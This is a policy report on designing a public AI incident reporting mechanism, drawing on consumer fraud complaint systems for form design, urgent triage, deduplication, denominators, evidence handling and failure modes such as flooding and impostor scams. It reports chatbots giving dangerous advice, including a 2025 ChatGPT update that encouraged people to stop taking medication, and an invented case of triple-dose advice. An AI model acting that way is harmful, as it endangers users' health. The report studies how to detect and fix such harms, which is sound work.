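A public AI incident reporting mechanism should let people describe what happened in their own words. It should acknowledge each report and send it to a body that can act on it. It also needs trained staff to sort reports, a way to recognise duplicates, and figures on how many people use each product.

Evidence from consumer fraud supports ten requirements, some more strongly than others. Three rest on measurements of the problem or the benefit: a short form, the removal of duplicates, and counts published with denominators, such as the number of users. A fourth, a separate lane for urgent reports, is also supported by figures, but they come from bank transfers. The other six rest on documented failures and judgement. Nobody has tested the full set on AI. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting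 for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, knew of no public mechanism in mainstream use that collects individual reports about an AI system and evaluates them together.

### What should the form ask?

The operator should first state what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Few systems tried both to learn from incidents and to hold someone accountable, because the two aims tend to need opposite designs. Airline staff, for example, report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. They would probably report less if a report could easily lead to a fine.

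Members of the public mostly report other people's products, so they have less to fear from enforcement. A public mechanism can therefore aim to find harmful faults and get them fixed, and leave companies' reports about themselves to a separate system. It should also tell readers that a report is an allegation and that report totals don't show how common a harm is. The CFPB gave similar reasons when it stopped publishing complaint narratives. These recommendations are judgements, because Wei and Heim compared designs without measuring which prevented more harm.

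The form should be short and begin by asking what happened. When the FTC cut the steps on its form and moved the narrative box forward, completed complaints rose by 28%, although it also changed its appeal to the public that day. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing AI reporting forms and found that the number of required fields ranged from four on one OpenAI form to as many as 20 at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The paper's own form, also called FLARE-AI, requires six fields and offers up to 30.

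A public form may need to screen for child sexual abuse material before people describe what happened, because submitting such material can be a crime even when it is evidence. FLARE-AI starts with a question about it, and people who answer yes get directions to the proper authorities and can't continue. A public form could do the same with a single line above the narrative box. It is less clear how well ordinary users would cope with the rest of FLARE-AI's form, because its designers tried early versions on security researchers.

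The questions should cover only what the reporter can know, since IC3 had to drop its menu of crime types after people chose the wrong ones. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose requires a model name, a model version and suspected contributing factors. A company could supply these, but many members of the public could not. A public form could instead ask what the person wanted the system to do, what it did, and what happened next. The template also lets people mark a date as known, estimated or unknown, which would help everyone.

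Trained staff or software can add technical labels afterwards and note how confident they are. Some labels will be easier to apply than others. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 reports and gives agreement on the labels as 100% for death by suicide but 76.8% for loss of insight (no longer recognising a delusion as one). The researchers also asked separate questions of people describing someone else's experience, such as how that person's behaviour had changed. A public form needs this option too, because relatives file many of the reports about the worst frauds.

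The mechanism should keep the original narrative after staff have labeled it, so that staff can later sort old reports into new categories, as the FTC's economists did. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) applies a similar method to AI, sorting social media comments about harm into categories after people wrote them. These examples show that later sorting is possible, but nobody has measured how much information a form without a narrative would lose.

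Some facts still need fields of their own, because staff can't count them reliably from narratives. The CFPB's form has no field for the amount lost, and the GAO still blamed data limitations in 2026 for the lack of a government-wide estimate of scam losses. An AI form should have four separate fields:

- **Product.** Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the user's location and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's app. Most forms ask only for the model. A user can usually give the name of the app and the time, which may be enough for the provider to work out the version.
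- **Harm.** A short list could include physical, psychological and financial harm, discrimination, and loss of privacy.
- **Severity.** The choices should describe consequences, such as "needed hospital treatment", because people's ideas of "serious" differ.
- **Evidence of AI involvement.** The form should ask why the person thinks AI was involved. They may have used the product themselves, received a notice, or guessed.

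IC3 counts any complaint that mentions AI as AI-related, which shows why a report should also record the person's reason for believing AI was involved. One job applicant quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* was rejected within five minutes and concluded from the speed that an AI had judged their expressions and intonation. They may be right, but a much simpler program could also have sent a quick rejection. Recording the reason lets an analyst separate such guesses from cases where the person was plainly using a chatbot.

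### What should happen to a report?

The mechanism should have an urgent lane for reports that can't wait in the normal queue. In fraud cases, the FBI's recovery rate for stolen bank transfers falls from 80% within 24 hours to zero at 72 hours. AI faults have no such fixed deadline, so recommending an urgent lane is partly a judgement, but a dangerous product can harm more people every day. A report should qualify if someone has died or needed hospital treatment, or if the reporter believes someone is still in danger. The form must also tell people in immediate danger to call the emergency services.

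Public complaints have led to a quick fix at least once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think the complaints worked partly because the fault affected many kinds of users and made for funny or alarming posts. Reddit accounts of people developing delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT did not lead to as decisive a response. Those cases were probably harder to fix, but an urgent lane for serious reports would at least bring in the ones that nobody wants to share online.

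Everyone who files should get an immediate receipt and a reply by a fixed date. The CFPB's 15-day limit for companies is a reasonable starting point. In the GAO's test, only three of 21 scam complaints reached a company. AI companies may not answer direct complaints either. One user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, had filed a formal disability rights complaint against OpenAI and heard nothing for more than a month. Meyer argues that silence makes people less likely to complain again, and cites research on customers who stay quiet because they expect no benefit. Nobody has measured how much a reply would increase reports about AI, so requiring one is a judgement.

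A reply does little good if nobody can act on the report. Staff should refer each serious case to a named body with legal power over the problem, and that body should record what it decided. The record matters because a referral doesn't guarantee an investigation. One British police force closed 96% of the fraud cases sent to it without further investigation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing regulators could deal with many risks that such reports uncover, and that checking their powers would show where new ones are needed. This argument is based on law and policy, and no one has tested it on a large set of reports.

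### Duplicates and denominators

Shared identifiers make it possible to remove duplicates. Australia's adjustments, mainly for duplicates, removed 6% of its scam reports but 17% of the losses. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the receiving body give each first report an ID, which the reporter can quote in later ones. This links updates from the same person, but it doesn't link Owen's report to one from his doctor.

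Three identifying numbers would make AI incidents easier to count. Each submission would get a *report number*. Staff would give reports about the same harm or near miss a shared *event number*, and events that seem to have the same cause a shared *fault number*. If one faulty model harms 1,000 people separately and 50 of them each file a report, the mechanism can publish 50 reports, 50 events and one suspected fault without deciding whether this is one incident or many. Fault numbers will sometimes be wrong, because similar AI answers can have different causes, so staff must be able to change them.

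Counts also need denominators. Across nine fraud cases, the complaint-to-victim ratio varied by a factor of about 400. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count of AI incidents combines three things:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose that in a year, reports of bad medical advice from a chatbot rise from 40 to 100, medical conversations rise from 10 million to 40 million, and the share of harmed people who report falls from 2% to 1%. The number of harms then rises from 2,000 to 10,000, or from 200 to 250 per million conversations. The chatbot has become more dangerous, but it seems safer because reports per million conversations have fallen from 4 to 2.5.

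Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "mitigating" when use rises but harm per use falls, and "escalating" when both rise. A trend is "concentrating" when use falls but harm per use rises, and "receding" when neither rises. They point out that trends are reliable if the reporting rate is stable. A new mechanism's rate won't be stable, because more people will hear of it each year. The operator should therefore publish the number of uses beside each incident count and run a regular survey to estimate how many people report incidents.

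Mengesha and colleagues also recommend defining the question before counting: "Among [these people or conversations], how many [harms] per [period]?" Their case study shows that a loosely defined count can mislead badly. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries were individual cases, which account for almost none of that total. The rest were safety tests and broad accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. If no usable denominator exists, the operator should say so and not publish a rate.

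### What should each record contain?

The specification below combines these requirements in one record. The reporter has to answer seven questions, but can answer "don't know" to any question except the first. The "receiving body" is the regulator or other authority to which staff refer the case.

| Field | Who fills it in | Required? | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Reporter | Yes | Staff and receiving body; the public after redaction, if the reporter agrees |
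| Product or organisation | Reporter; staff correct errors | Yes | Staff, receiving body and company; the public once the company has had 15 days to respond |
| Date and time | Reporter, as known, estimated or unknown | Yes | Staff, receiving body and company; the public sees only the month |
| State or country | Reporter | Yes | Staff, receiving body and company; the public in totals |
| Kind of harm | Reporter | Yes | Everyone |
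| Severity, and whether anyone is still in danger | Reporter; staff check it | Yes | Everyone |
| Why the reporter thinks AI was involved | Reporter | Yes | Staff, receiving body and company; the public in totals |
| Relationship to the person harmed | Reporter | No | Staff and receiving body |
| Contact details | Reporter | No | Staff; others only with permission |
| Conversation, screenshots or letters | Reporter | No | Staff; others only with permission |
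| Report, event and fault numbers | Software assigns the first, staff the others | Yes | Staff, receiving body and company; the reporter sees the report number |
| Technical labels and confidence in them | Staff or software | No | Staff, receiving body and company; the public in totals |
| Model version, settings and relevant logs | Provider or deployer | On request, or by law where one applies | Staff and receiving body |
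| Company's response | Provider or deployer | On request, or by law where one applies | Everyone, without personal details |
| Referral, decision and reply | Staff and receiving body | Yes | Reporter, staff and receiving body; the public in totals |

Deciding what to publish requires judgement. Naming a product helps other users but can be unfair to the company. The 15-day wait and the published response reduce that risk but don't remove it.

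### Who has the evidence?

The evidence of an AI failure is often in a conversation that only the user and the provider can see. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old man who took sodium bromide for three months after asking ChatGPT about his diet. He went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors who wrote up the case never had his conversation log and, as The Jerusalem Post reports, accepted that they would never know for certain what ChatGPT had told him. It may have recommended the chemical, or he may have misread a harmless answer.

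A user can usually copy or screenshot a conversation, and some services let people download their history. These records show what the user asked and what the system answered, but they often lack the exact model version, the deployer's hidden instructions, any stored information about the user that affected the answer, and the safety filters' decisions. Repeating the question later may not reproduce the answer, because the same model can respond differently each time and the provider may have replaced it.

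As soon as a serious report arrives, staff should ask the provider to preserve its records. To find the right conversation, the provider needs a time and usually some account information, which the reporter has to agree to share. The form should also advise people to save a copy before they delete anything. One person in *Move Fast and Mend Things* had deleted their chat history and account to quit AI, but was frightened afterwards about the intrusive thoughts they had discussed.

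The provider doesn't always have records of an incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trouble observing incidents. It calls for reporting to cover everyone between the developer and the user. If a small company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the reporting system's staff must ask that company for records. If the user runs the model at home, the only log may be on the user's computer.

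A person affected by a software decision may have no conversation to save. Lena, a hypothetical applicant whom software wrongly rejected for disability support, has only a letter. The form should accept that letter, and the body receiving the report should demand the rest of the information from the benefits agency.

Conversations can also reveal a lot that is unrelated to the incident, including information about other people. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that monitors collect as little sensitive data as possible, and warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has replaced their names. They acknowledge that collecting less data conflicts with keeping enough detail to trace what went wrong.

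A reasonable compromise for public reports is to ask for the relevant exchange and request more only if staff need it. The form should ask separately for permission to share the conversation with the company, share the person's name, and publish the narrative. Before publication, staff should remove names, exact dates, and mentions of small towns or rare illnesses. They should delete attachments when they no longer need them for the case.

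### One report from start to finish

Suppose a mechanism that meets these requirements exists. Owen, the invented patient from the previous section, misses a dose of heart medicine, asks a popular chatbot what to do, and takes three times his usual amount on its advice. The next morning, he files a report on his phone from his hospital bed.

He writes four sentences about what he asked, what the chatbot answered and how he ended up in hospital. He names the app, gives the time as about 8 pm, gives his state, and selects physical harm and hospital treatment. To explain why he thinks AI was involved, he chooses "I was using the product myself". He attaches a screenshot of the question and answer but leaves out the rest of the conversation, which is about his divorce. He gives an email address and lets staff share the screenshot and his account details with the provider, but not publish his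 story. He immediately receives a receipt with a report number.

The report goes into the urgent queue because it contains the words "hospital treatment". A staff pharmacist reads it within an hour and asks the chatbot Owen's question 20 times. Three of the answers recommend a dangerous dose. She would have kept the case open even if none had, because the model may have changed overnight. She alerts the provider and asks it to preserve its records.

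The provider finds Owen's conversation and confirms that it had released a new version of the model four days earlier. In those four days, users had 400 conversations about missed doses of this medicine, and 60 of them contained dangerous advice. The provider returns to the older version that evening. It can't tell from its logs how many users followed the advice, so it needed Owen's report to learn that anyone had been hurt.

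Two related reports arrive that week. One is from a hospital doctor and turns out to be about Owen, so staff give it the same event number. The other is from a pharmacist in another state who stopped a customer from taking a triple dose. Staff give this near miss its own event number but the same fault number. The mechanism now has three reports, two events and one suspected fault. Staff add a label for harmful medical advice and mark the new model version as the probable cause.

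They also refer the case to the attorney general of Owen's state, who enforces consumer protection law. The attorney general may find that the provider broke no law, but has to record that decision. On the fifteenth day, Owen gets a reply explaining what the provider found, what it changed and whether the attorney general opened an investigation.

Staff later publish the counts: one harmful event and one near miss, alongside the 400 conversations and 60 dangerous answers. Only two of the 60 answers are known to have led to a reported event, so a reader who saw only the reported events would badly underestimate the fault. Staff leave out Owen's state and the name of the medicine because, with so few cases, those details could identify him.

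The example assumes that the provider cooperates. If the provider ignored the alert, staff could still warn the public about the pharmacist's test results and tell Owen in their reply that the company had not answered. But they could not force the company to turn off the model. That would require legal power, which no current law clearly gives an American agency in a case like Owen's.

### How do the rival proposals compare?

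Several published proposals cover parts of this design. The most specialised, *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026), proposes a dedicated AI hotline for state attorneys general, ideally run jointly by all 50 states. Frazier argues that a separate hotline would be easier to find and would collect more precise information than an AI option added to an existing form. It would also invite positive and neutral accounts, so that officials don't base their view of AI only on complaints and headlines.

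Positive accounts could help an attorney general understand how people use a product, but they can't be used to calculate how often it causes harm. If 300 people praise a chatbot and 100 complain, that doesn't mean 25% of users were harmed, because both groups chose to write in. Frazier acknowledges that the people who respond may not resemble the public. His proposal's greater strength is that it sends reports directly to officials who can sue.

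Meyer's proposed Complaints.gov would build on existing complaint systems. It would start as a simple website that directs people to the right one of at least 176 systems. In the second phase, agencies could keep their own forms and connect them to a shared system. In the third, people could file complaints and follow their cases on the site, and companies would reply there. The public could search redacted narratives if the people who wrote them agreed. Meyer calls this approach "no wrong door". It suits Lena particularly well because she knows she has a problem with her benefits but doesn't know that AI is involved. However, the proposal includes no questions specific to AI, and the later phases work only if many agencies choose to connect.

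Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to create a voluntary national hub. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* proposes putting it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that does not regulate companies. The form would require as little information as possible but leave room for much more, and reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The hub would accept reports of hazards as well as incidents. This design could encourage companies and their employees to share problems, but it offers much less to someone like Owen. NIST could study his report and write better standards, but it could not order the provider to do anything.

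*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from CSET at Georgetown University, recommends combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own easily accessible route. A central authority would set minimum standards for the data, and an independent agency would investigate major incidents. The proposal draws on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, where systems that relied on one kind of reporting had gaps. It is the broadest of the four plans, but Dixon and Frase deliberately leave the content of the reports to later work.

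Wei and Heim's framework for choosing a design has seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. The mechanism described here is meant to find and fix faults. It takes reports from the public about safety and rights incidents, including near misses. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and leads to referral and publication. The framework helps identify decisions that nobody has made, but it doesn't cover the details of a reporting form.

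| Requirement | Frazier | Meyer | Robusto | Dixon and Frase | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a dimension |
| Short form that begins with the story | Not specified | Simple form | Few required fields | Easy access | Not covered |
| Plain questions, technical labels later | Not specified | Plain questions | NIST could build a taxonomy | Standard categories | Not covered |
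| Kept narrative | Not specified | Yes, and public with consent | Not specified | Not specified | Not covered |
| Separate fields for AI incidents | AI-specific, but no list | No | Not specified | Standard data, but no list | Not covered |
| Urgent lane | No | No | No | No | No |
| Receipt and reply | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Referral to a body with power | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through investigators | Discussed |
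| Shared identifiers | No | Partly, through case tracking | No | No | No |
| Counts with denominators | No | No | No | No | No |

A proposal may omit a requirement that its author would accept. Frazier and Robusto wrote short pieces, and Meyer notes that researchers compare companies by complaints per loan or account, though she doesn't propose publishing such rates. But none of the proposals includes an urgent lane or denominators, which is a serious weakness. Without an urgent lane, Owen's report could wait in a queue while the chatbot gave the same advice to others. The most popular product would also usually look like the most dangerous if report counts weren't adjusted for how much each product is used.

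Meyer's network comes closest to meeting the requirements, and an AI form and a specialist team would improve the fit. Because the network depends on so many agencies, a few states could start sooner with something like Frazier's hotline, if it used common fields and replied to people who filed reports. The NIST hub and the mandatory part of the CSET plan could then collect what companies know.

Any government reporting service would also need to collect reports that people send elsewhere. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A chatbot's own "report a problem" button could offer to send a copy to the government service. This would reach people when something goes wrong and make the service much less dependent on advertising.

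### Which trade-offs remain?

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and found that people who file reports want a simple form, while those who receive them want as much detail as possible. A short form with follow-up questions is the best compromise, but some people will not answer the follow-up questions. If only 400 of 1,000 people answer them, staff will lack full details for the other 600 cases, and the 400 probably have more time, better records or stronger feelings than the rest. Staff can reduce this problem by asking follow-up questions only about serious or unusual reports.

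Anonymity makes some people more willing to report but makes their reports harder to use. Only three of the 12 forms in the FLARE-AI survey allow it. Wei and Heim identify fear of exposure and retaliation as a main reason that individuals stay silent, but note that anonymous reports can be less reliable and impossible to follow up. The risk of retaliation depends on who is reporting. AI company employees could lose their jobs, so New York's attorney general lets them file anonymously (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

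Most chatbot users face less danger of retaliation, though what they wrote may embarrass them. Confidential reporting, in which only staff know the person's name, should suit most of them. Others could file anonymously and use their report number and a password to read questions from staff. But if Owen had done this and withheld his account details, the provider might never have found his conversation.

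A single contact point is easier to find, but a specialist agency knows what to do with the report. One contact point can serve several agencies. The National Response Center, run by the US Coast Guard, takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the agency responsible. FLARE-AI does something similar for AI flaws by allowing one submission to go to many developers, agencies and databases.

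Reports about AI are harder to sort than reports about oil spills, because the harm could involve medicine, credit, policing or almost anything else. The pharmacist who tested Owen's question might not recognise an unlawful benefits decision, and a small service can't keep an expert in every field on duty. Sorting mistakes can also harm the person who made the report. If staff treated Lena's report as a complaint about software and sent it to the company that made the program, she could miss the deadline to appeal her rejection.

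## How would such a mechanism fail, and how would anyone notice?

A public reporting mechanism for AI incidents could receive more reports than its staff can handle. People could file false reports, or cheat those who file honest ones. Officials and journalists could misread the counts, and serious reports could sit unread. Fraud agencies have had versions of all these problems. Auditors often can't detect them from the reports alone, because a system that turns honest people away may look like one with few incidents to report. They therefore need outside evidence, such as test reports, surveys and company logs.

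### Flooding

The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit reports in 2025, 3,654% more than in 2019. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, reports that the monthly number rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025.

Some of this volume comes from people who file several complaints about one problem. The same wrong debt can appear in the files of all three large credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), and the CFPB lets people complain about up to four companies in one session. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) shows that in 2020, people with credit report problems made up 35.1% of complainants but sent 59.2% of complaints. They averaged 3.41 complaints each, compared with 1.19 for people with credit card problems.

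Credit repair firms, which charge customers to get negative entries removed from their credit reports, also file in bulk. It is hard to say how much of the growth in complaints they cause. Complaints grew by 3.4 million in 2025, and the number that companies returned that year because of suspected fraud or an unauthorised third party was less than a sixth of that increase. Either companies failed to detect most of the abuse, or most of the growth came from people with a real grievance.

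Some evidence suggests that there are real grievances. According to the CFPB, the three credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. This relief is usually a change to a credit file. But a bureau may sometimes find it cheaper to delete an entry than to check it.

Differences between states suggest that faulty credit files don't explain all the credit reporting complaints. Per resident, Georgia sent about 29 times as many of these complaints as Vermont in 2025, but only about four times as many about bank accounts. Georgians may well have more trouble with their credit reports, but a gap so much larger in one category could also reflect local credit repair firms or advice that spreads from person to person.

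### The cost of strict screening

In 2020 and 2021, the three credit bureaus tried to screen out credit repair firms and ended up ignoring complaints from many ordinary people. They gave no real answer to complaints they suspected a third party had written, and treated similar wording as a sign of this. For mailed letters, Experian also compared ink colours and fonts, and TransUnion compared envelopes. The filters caught people who had copied the sample letters the CFPB and FTC publish. The share of complaints that ended in reported relief fell from nearly 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021.

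The bureaus eased these filters between December 2021 and April 2022, which let the CFPB test them. A good filter removes weak complaints, so the ones that pass should succeed more often. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) looked only at complaints that received an individual reply from bureau staff who worked both before and after the change. The share that ended in relief rose from 14% under the strict filters to more than 56% afterwards. Nearly 24,000 people whose earlier complaints had gone unanswered later got relief.

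The result is the opposite of what an effective filter should produce, although the comparison doesn't isolate the filters' effect. The CFPB publicly criticised the bureaus in January 2022, so they may also have become more willing to correct files. The agency has since found that companies used different definitions of relief.

The CFPB now screens complaints more strictly. Its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) says it stops processing complaints when it believes a third party is hiding its involvement. The CFPB also tells third parties to disclose their role, and it plans to validate addresses. Identity checks are less likely than wording checks to flag someone who copied a sample letter, but they can still deter people who distrust the government from complaining.

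### Complaints written with AI

Many people now use AI to help write complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 687,241 consumer complaints and estimated how much of the text a language model had written or substantially changed. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024, compared with a false positive rate of about 1.5% on text from before ChatGPT. The estimate may have grown more slowly in the second year because fewer new people were taking up AI, or because newer models' writing was harder to detect.

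AI help is not a sign of a false complaint. The estimated share of complaints written with AI help was slightly higher in areas with fewer university graduates (19.9%, compared with 17.4% elsewhere), which suggests that some people use AI because they find formal writing difficult. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites observational and experimental work by Sang and Bae, who also found that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT.

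The CFPB views the surge in complaints more negatively and partly blames AI for it. The timing is weak evidence for this, because complaints had already almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But AI agents (software that can act on a user's behalf) remove much of the effort that once limited how many complaints a person or firm could file.

AI also makes similar wording a much less reliable sign that complaints came from the same person. In 2023, the CFPB printed a dispute letter written by ChatGPT and pointed out that letters from different prompts often share phrases. A filter for similar wording could therefore reject complaints from two strangers who had each asked AI for help with the writing. The same filter would miss someone who flooded the system with a thousand AI-written letters, each worded differently.

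Similar wording would be an even less reliable warning sign for AI incidents, because people harmed by the same fault may describe it in nearly the same words. A better sign would be reports growing much faster than the number of distinct people filing them, or than the number of matching conversations providers can find.

### Exaggeration, sabotage and impostors

FBI officials told Bagdoyan and his colleagues that some fraud victims overstate their losses to get help sooner. Many AI harms have no dollar amount to inflate, but a severity question creates the same temptation if the answer decides whose report staff read first. The sign would be that the share of reports marked urgent grows while the number that staff can confirm does not.

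A company could also file false reports about a rival's product or pay others to do it. The closest precedent in fraud complaint systems is businesses that dispute accurate debts through the CFPB. They want to improve their customers' credit scores, not harm a competitor, but they show that some firms will file unfounded complaints for profit.

A new AI mechanism would be easier to manipulate than the CFPB's complaint system because it would receive far fewer reports. If a typical chatbot drew 60 reports a year, 40 false ones could make it look much more dangerous than its rivals, whereas 40 would make no difference among 6.6 million complaints. Sabotage would probably show up as a burst of reports about one product, from people who can't provide the conversation in question, with no matching rise in problems in surveys or the provider's logs. The provider has an interest in calling genuine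 reports fake, so its word alone isn't enough to establish sabotage.

Criminals can also exploit people who have already reported a harm. In a recovery scam, they pose as lawyers or officials and offer to get a victim's money back. IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about these scams in 2025, with losses of about $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. That is about $133,000 per complaint, more than six times the IC3 average. In one scheme, the criminals pretended to be IC3 employees.

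People who report an AI incident would be similarly vulnerable. They expect a call or email from staff, and their reports may describe an illness or an embarrassing conversation that a blackmailer could use. The operator would probably learn of the impersonation when people asked about messages that its staff had never sent. But people fooled by a convincing impostor have no reason to ask, so a lack of questions would be weak evidence that no one was impersonating staff.

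### Mistaking more reports for more harm

Complaints can rise even when companies treat their customers no worse than before. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) lists three other possible explanations for a rise in complaints to the CFPB: more people may have heard of the agency, tight budgets may make people less willing to overlook a fee, or fraudsters may be gaming the system.

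News coverage can raise a count too. Complaints to the CFPB about checking and savings accounts jumped in early 2025, after the agency announced several enforcement cases. People who saw the announcements probably remembered old problems or learned where to complain. Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) reports that IC3's complaints about government impostors rose from about 17,300 in 2024 to nearly 32,500 in 2025. The crime may well have become more common, but the count would also rise if more victims had learned about IC3.

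McGregor writes that the AI Incident Database still constantly refines its criteria for accepting incidents, so its totals from different years may not be comparable.

An invented example shows how far a count can mislead. Suppose a chatbot becomes safer while its user base grows and a publicity campaign teaches people where to report harm:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 16 million | × 1.6 |
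| Harms per million users | 200 | 125 | × 0.625 |
| Total harms | 2,000 | 2,000 | None |
| Share of harms reported | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Reports | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Reports per million users | 10 | 12.5 | × 1.25 |

Suppose a chatbot's user base grows by 60% and the share of harms reported doubles, while the total number of harms stays the same. Reports double, even though the risk to each user falls by 37.5%. Dividing reports by users doesn't reveal the improvement, because reports per million users still rise by 25%. To see that the chatbot has become safer, an analyst also needs to know how the share of harms reported has changed.

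That share will always be uncertain. Suppose a survey in the second year can only place it between 7% and 13%. The 200 reports then imply between about 1,540 and 2,860 harms, or 96 to 179 per million users. Even the highest rate is below the first year's 200 per million, so the chatbot probably did become safer. But the first year's figure would have its own margin of error, and the two margins together could easily hide a smaller improvement.

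Reports can rise because of publicity or because of a new fault, and checking which reports are rising is one way to catch a misreading early. Publicity tends to increase reports about many products and many kinds of harm at once, while a new fault is more likely to affect one product, often soon after an update. These patterns don't always hold, because news coverage can focus on a single product and many apps can use the same faulty model.

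### Neglect

A neglected complaint system can still have a high rate of on-time responses. In 2025, companies answered nearly all complaints sent to them by the CFPB on time. But by the middle of that year, each of the three credit bureaus was taking more than 50 days on average, just inside the 60-day limit, to answer the complaints that the CFPB is legally required to send them.

A timely reply may also be useless. The CFPB found that the bureaus sent some identical or nearly identical responses more than 1,000 times. One person told the agency in 2022, "I keep receiving the same response for every complaint I submit."

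Changing the definition of a backlog can hide delays. The CFPB now counts a complaint as part of its backlog only after it has waited more than 30 days. This sensibly separates stuck cases from new ones, but the reported backlog would shrink even if staff worked no faster. Thirty days would also be far too long to leave a report that a chatbot is recommending dangerous doses.

A system can keep collecting complaints after the agency that runs it has lost interest in acting on them. Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* notes that the CFPB dismissed six enforcement cases about credit reporting, credit monitoring or credit repair after the change of administration, while credit reporting complaints reached a record. The number of complaints that led to an investigation, a penalty or a changed product would give a better idea of what the system achieved than the total, which alone would suggest that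 it was busy and successful.

Political caution can also narrow what an AI incident reporting mechanism collects. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, where he expects less political resistance, and hopes they will expand to other incidents later. If they never do, the mechanism could appear to work well while collecting no reports of wrong medical advice or unfair benefits decisions.

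Some people will stop complaining. The CFPB interviewed people who had disputed errors in their credit reports, and some had given up and were living with the wrong information. The 24,000 people who got relief after the bureaus eased their filters had kept complaining, but nobody knows how many others had stopped.

A fall in reports is therefore as ambiguous as a rise. For example, the CFPB now tells consumers to go to the credit bureaus first. In the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Trump Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Takes Steps to Reduce the Number*, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center says this looks like an effort to stifle complaints, and that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require this step. The CFPB says it is following a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets out how people dispute errors with the bureaus. If complaints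 fall, the agency could take this as proof that it has deterred abuse, while its critics could conclude that the new step keeps victims from complaining. The number of complaints could not settle the argument, but a survey of people who started a complaint and didn't finish it might.

### Planted reports and surveys

Auditors can test a mechanism by filing reports of their own, as the GAO did with its invented scams. Because they know what each report contains, they can check whether staff gave it the right priority, sent it to the right body and replied.

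AI makes part of this test easier, because an auditor can ask a chatbot a real question, get a bad answer and report it as a near miss, which gives the provider a real conversation to find. The auditor should not invent an injury, because staff might warn the public about it or take time away from someone who is really hurt. The auditor also needs to give an independent person a sealed list of the planted reports, so that somebody can remove them from the counts.

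Planted reports can also reveal unfair screening. Auditors could describe the same near miss in polished prose, in poor English and in AI-drafted text, then compare what happens to each report. If staff answer the polished reports and discard the others, the screening has the same fault as the credit bureaus' filters.

A small test can find a serious failure but can't rule one out. If auditors plant 30 reports and all 30 reach the right body, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Planted reports also give no information about people who never file.

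An auditor can reach those people by surveying a random sample of AI users, asking whether a system has harmed them, whether they reported it, and if not, why. The auditor can use the answers to estimate the reporting share needed in the chatbot example. The survey can also show whether people have heard of the mechanism and whether those who used it would use it again.

Rare harms are much harder to survey. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a survey of 10,000 users will find only about 10 victims. If just one in 200 of the other users wrongly blames the chatbot for an illness, the survey will add about 50 false cases to the 10 real ones. Auditors would need to interview everyone who said yes, and even then 10 victims are too few to estimate what share of victims file a report.

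### Checking reports against company logs

Auditors with access to a provider's logs can take a sample of reports and look for the matching conversations, which helps to identify false or confused reports. They can also take a random sample of conversations that the provider's monitors flagged and count how many led to a report. The auditors should draw both samples themselves, because a provider could choose flattering ones.

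Missing records don't prove that a reporter is lying. The CFPB asks people who complain about their credit reports whether they first raised the problem with the bureau, and then asks the bureau the same question. About 90% of people say they did. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this for about 37% of complaints and TransUnion for about 30%, while Experian's rate was close to the 90% that consumers reported.

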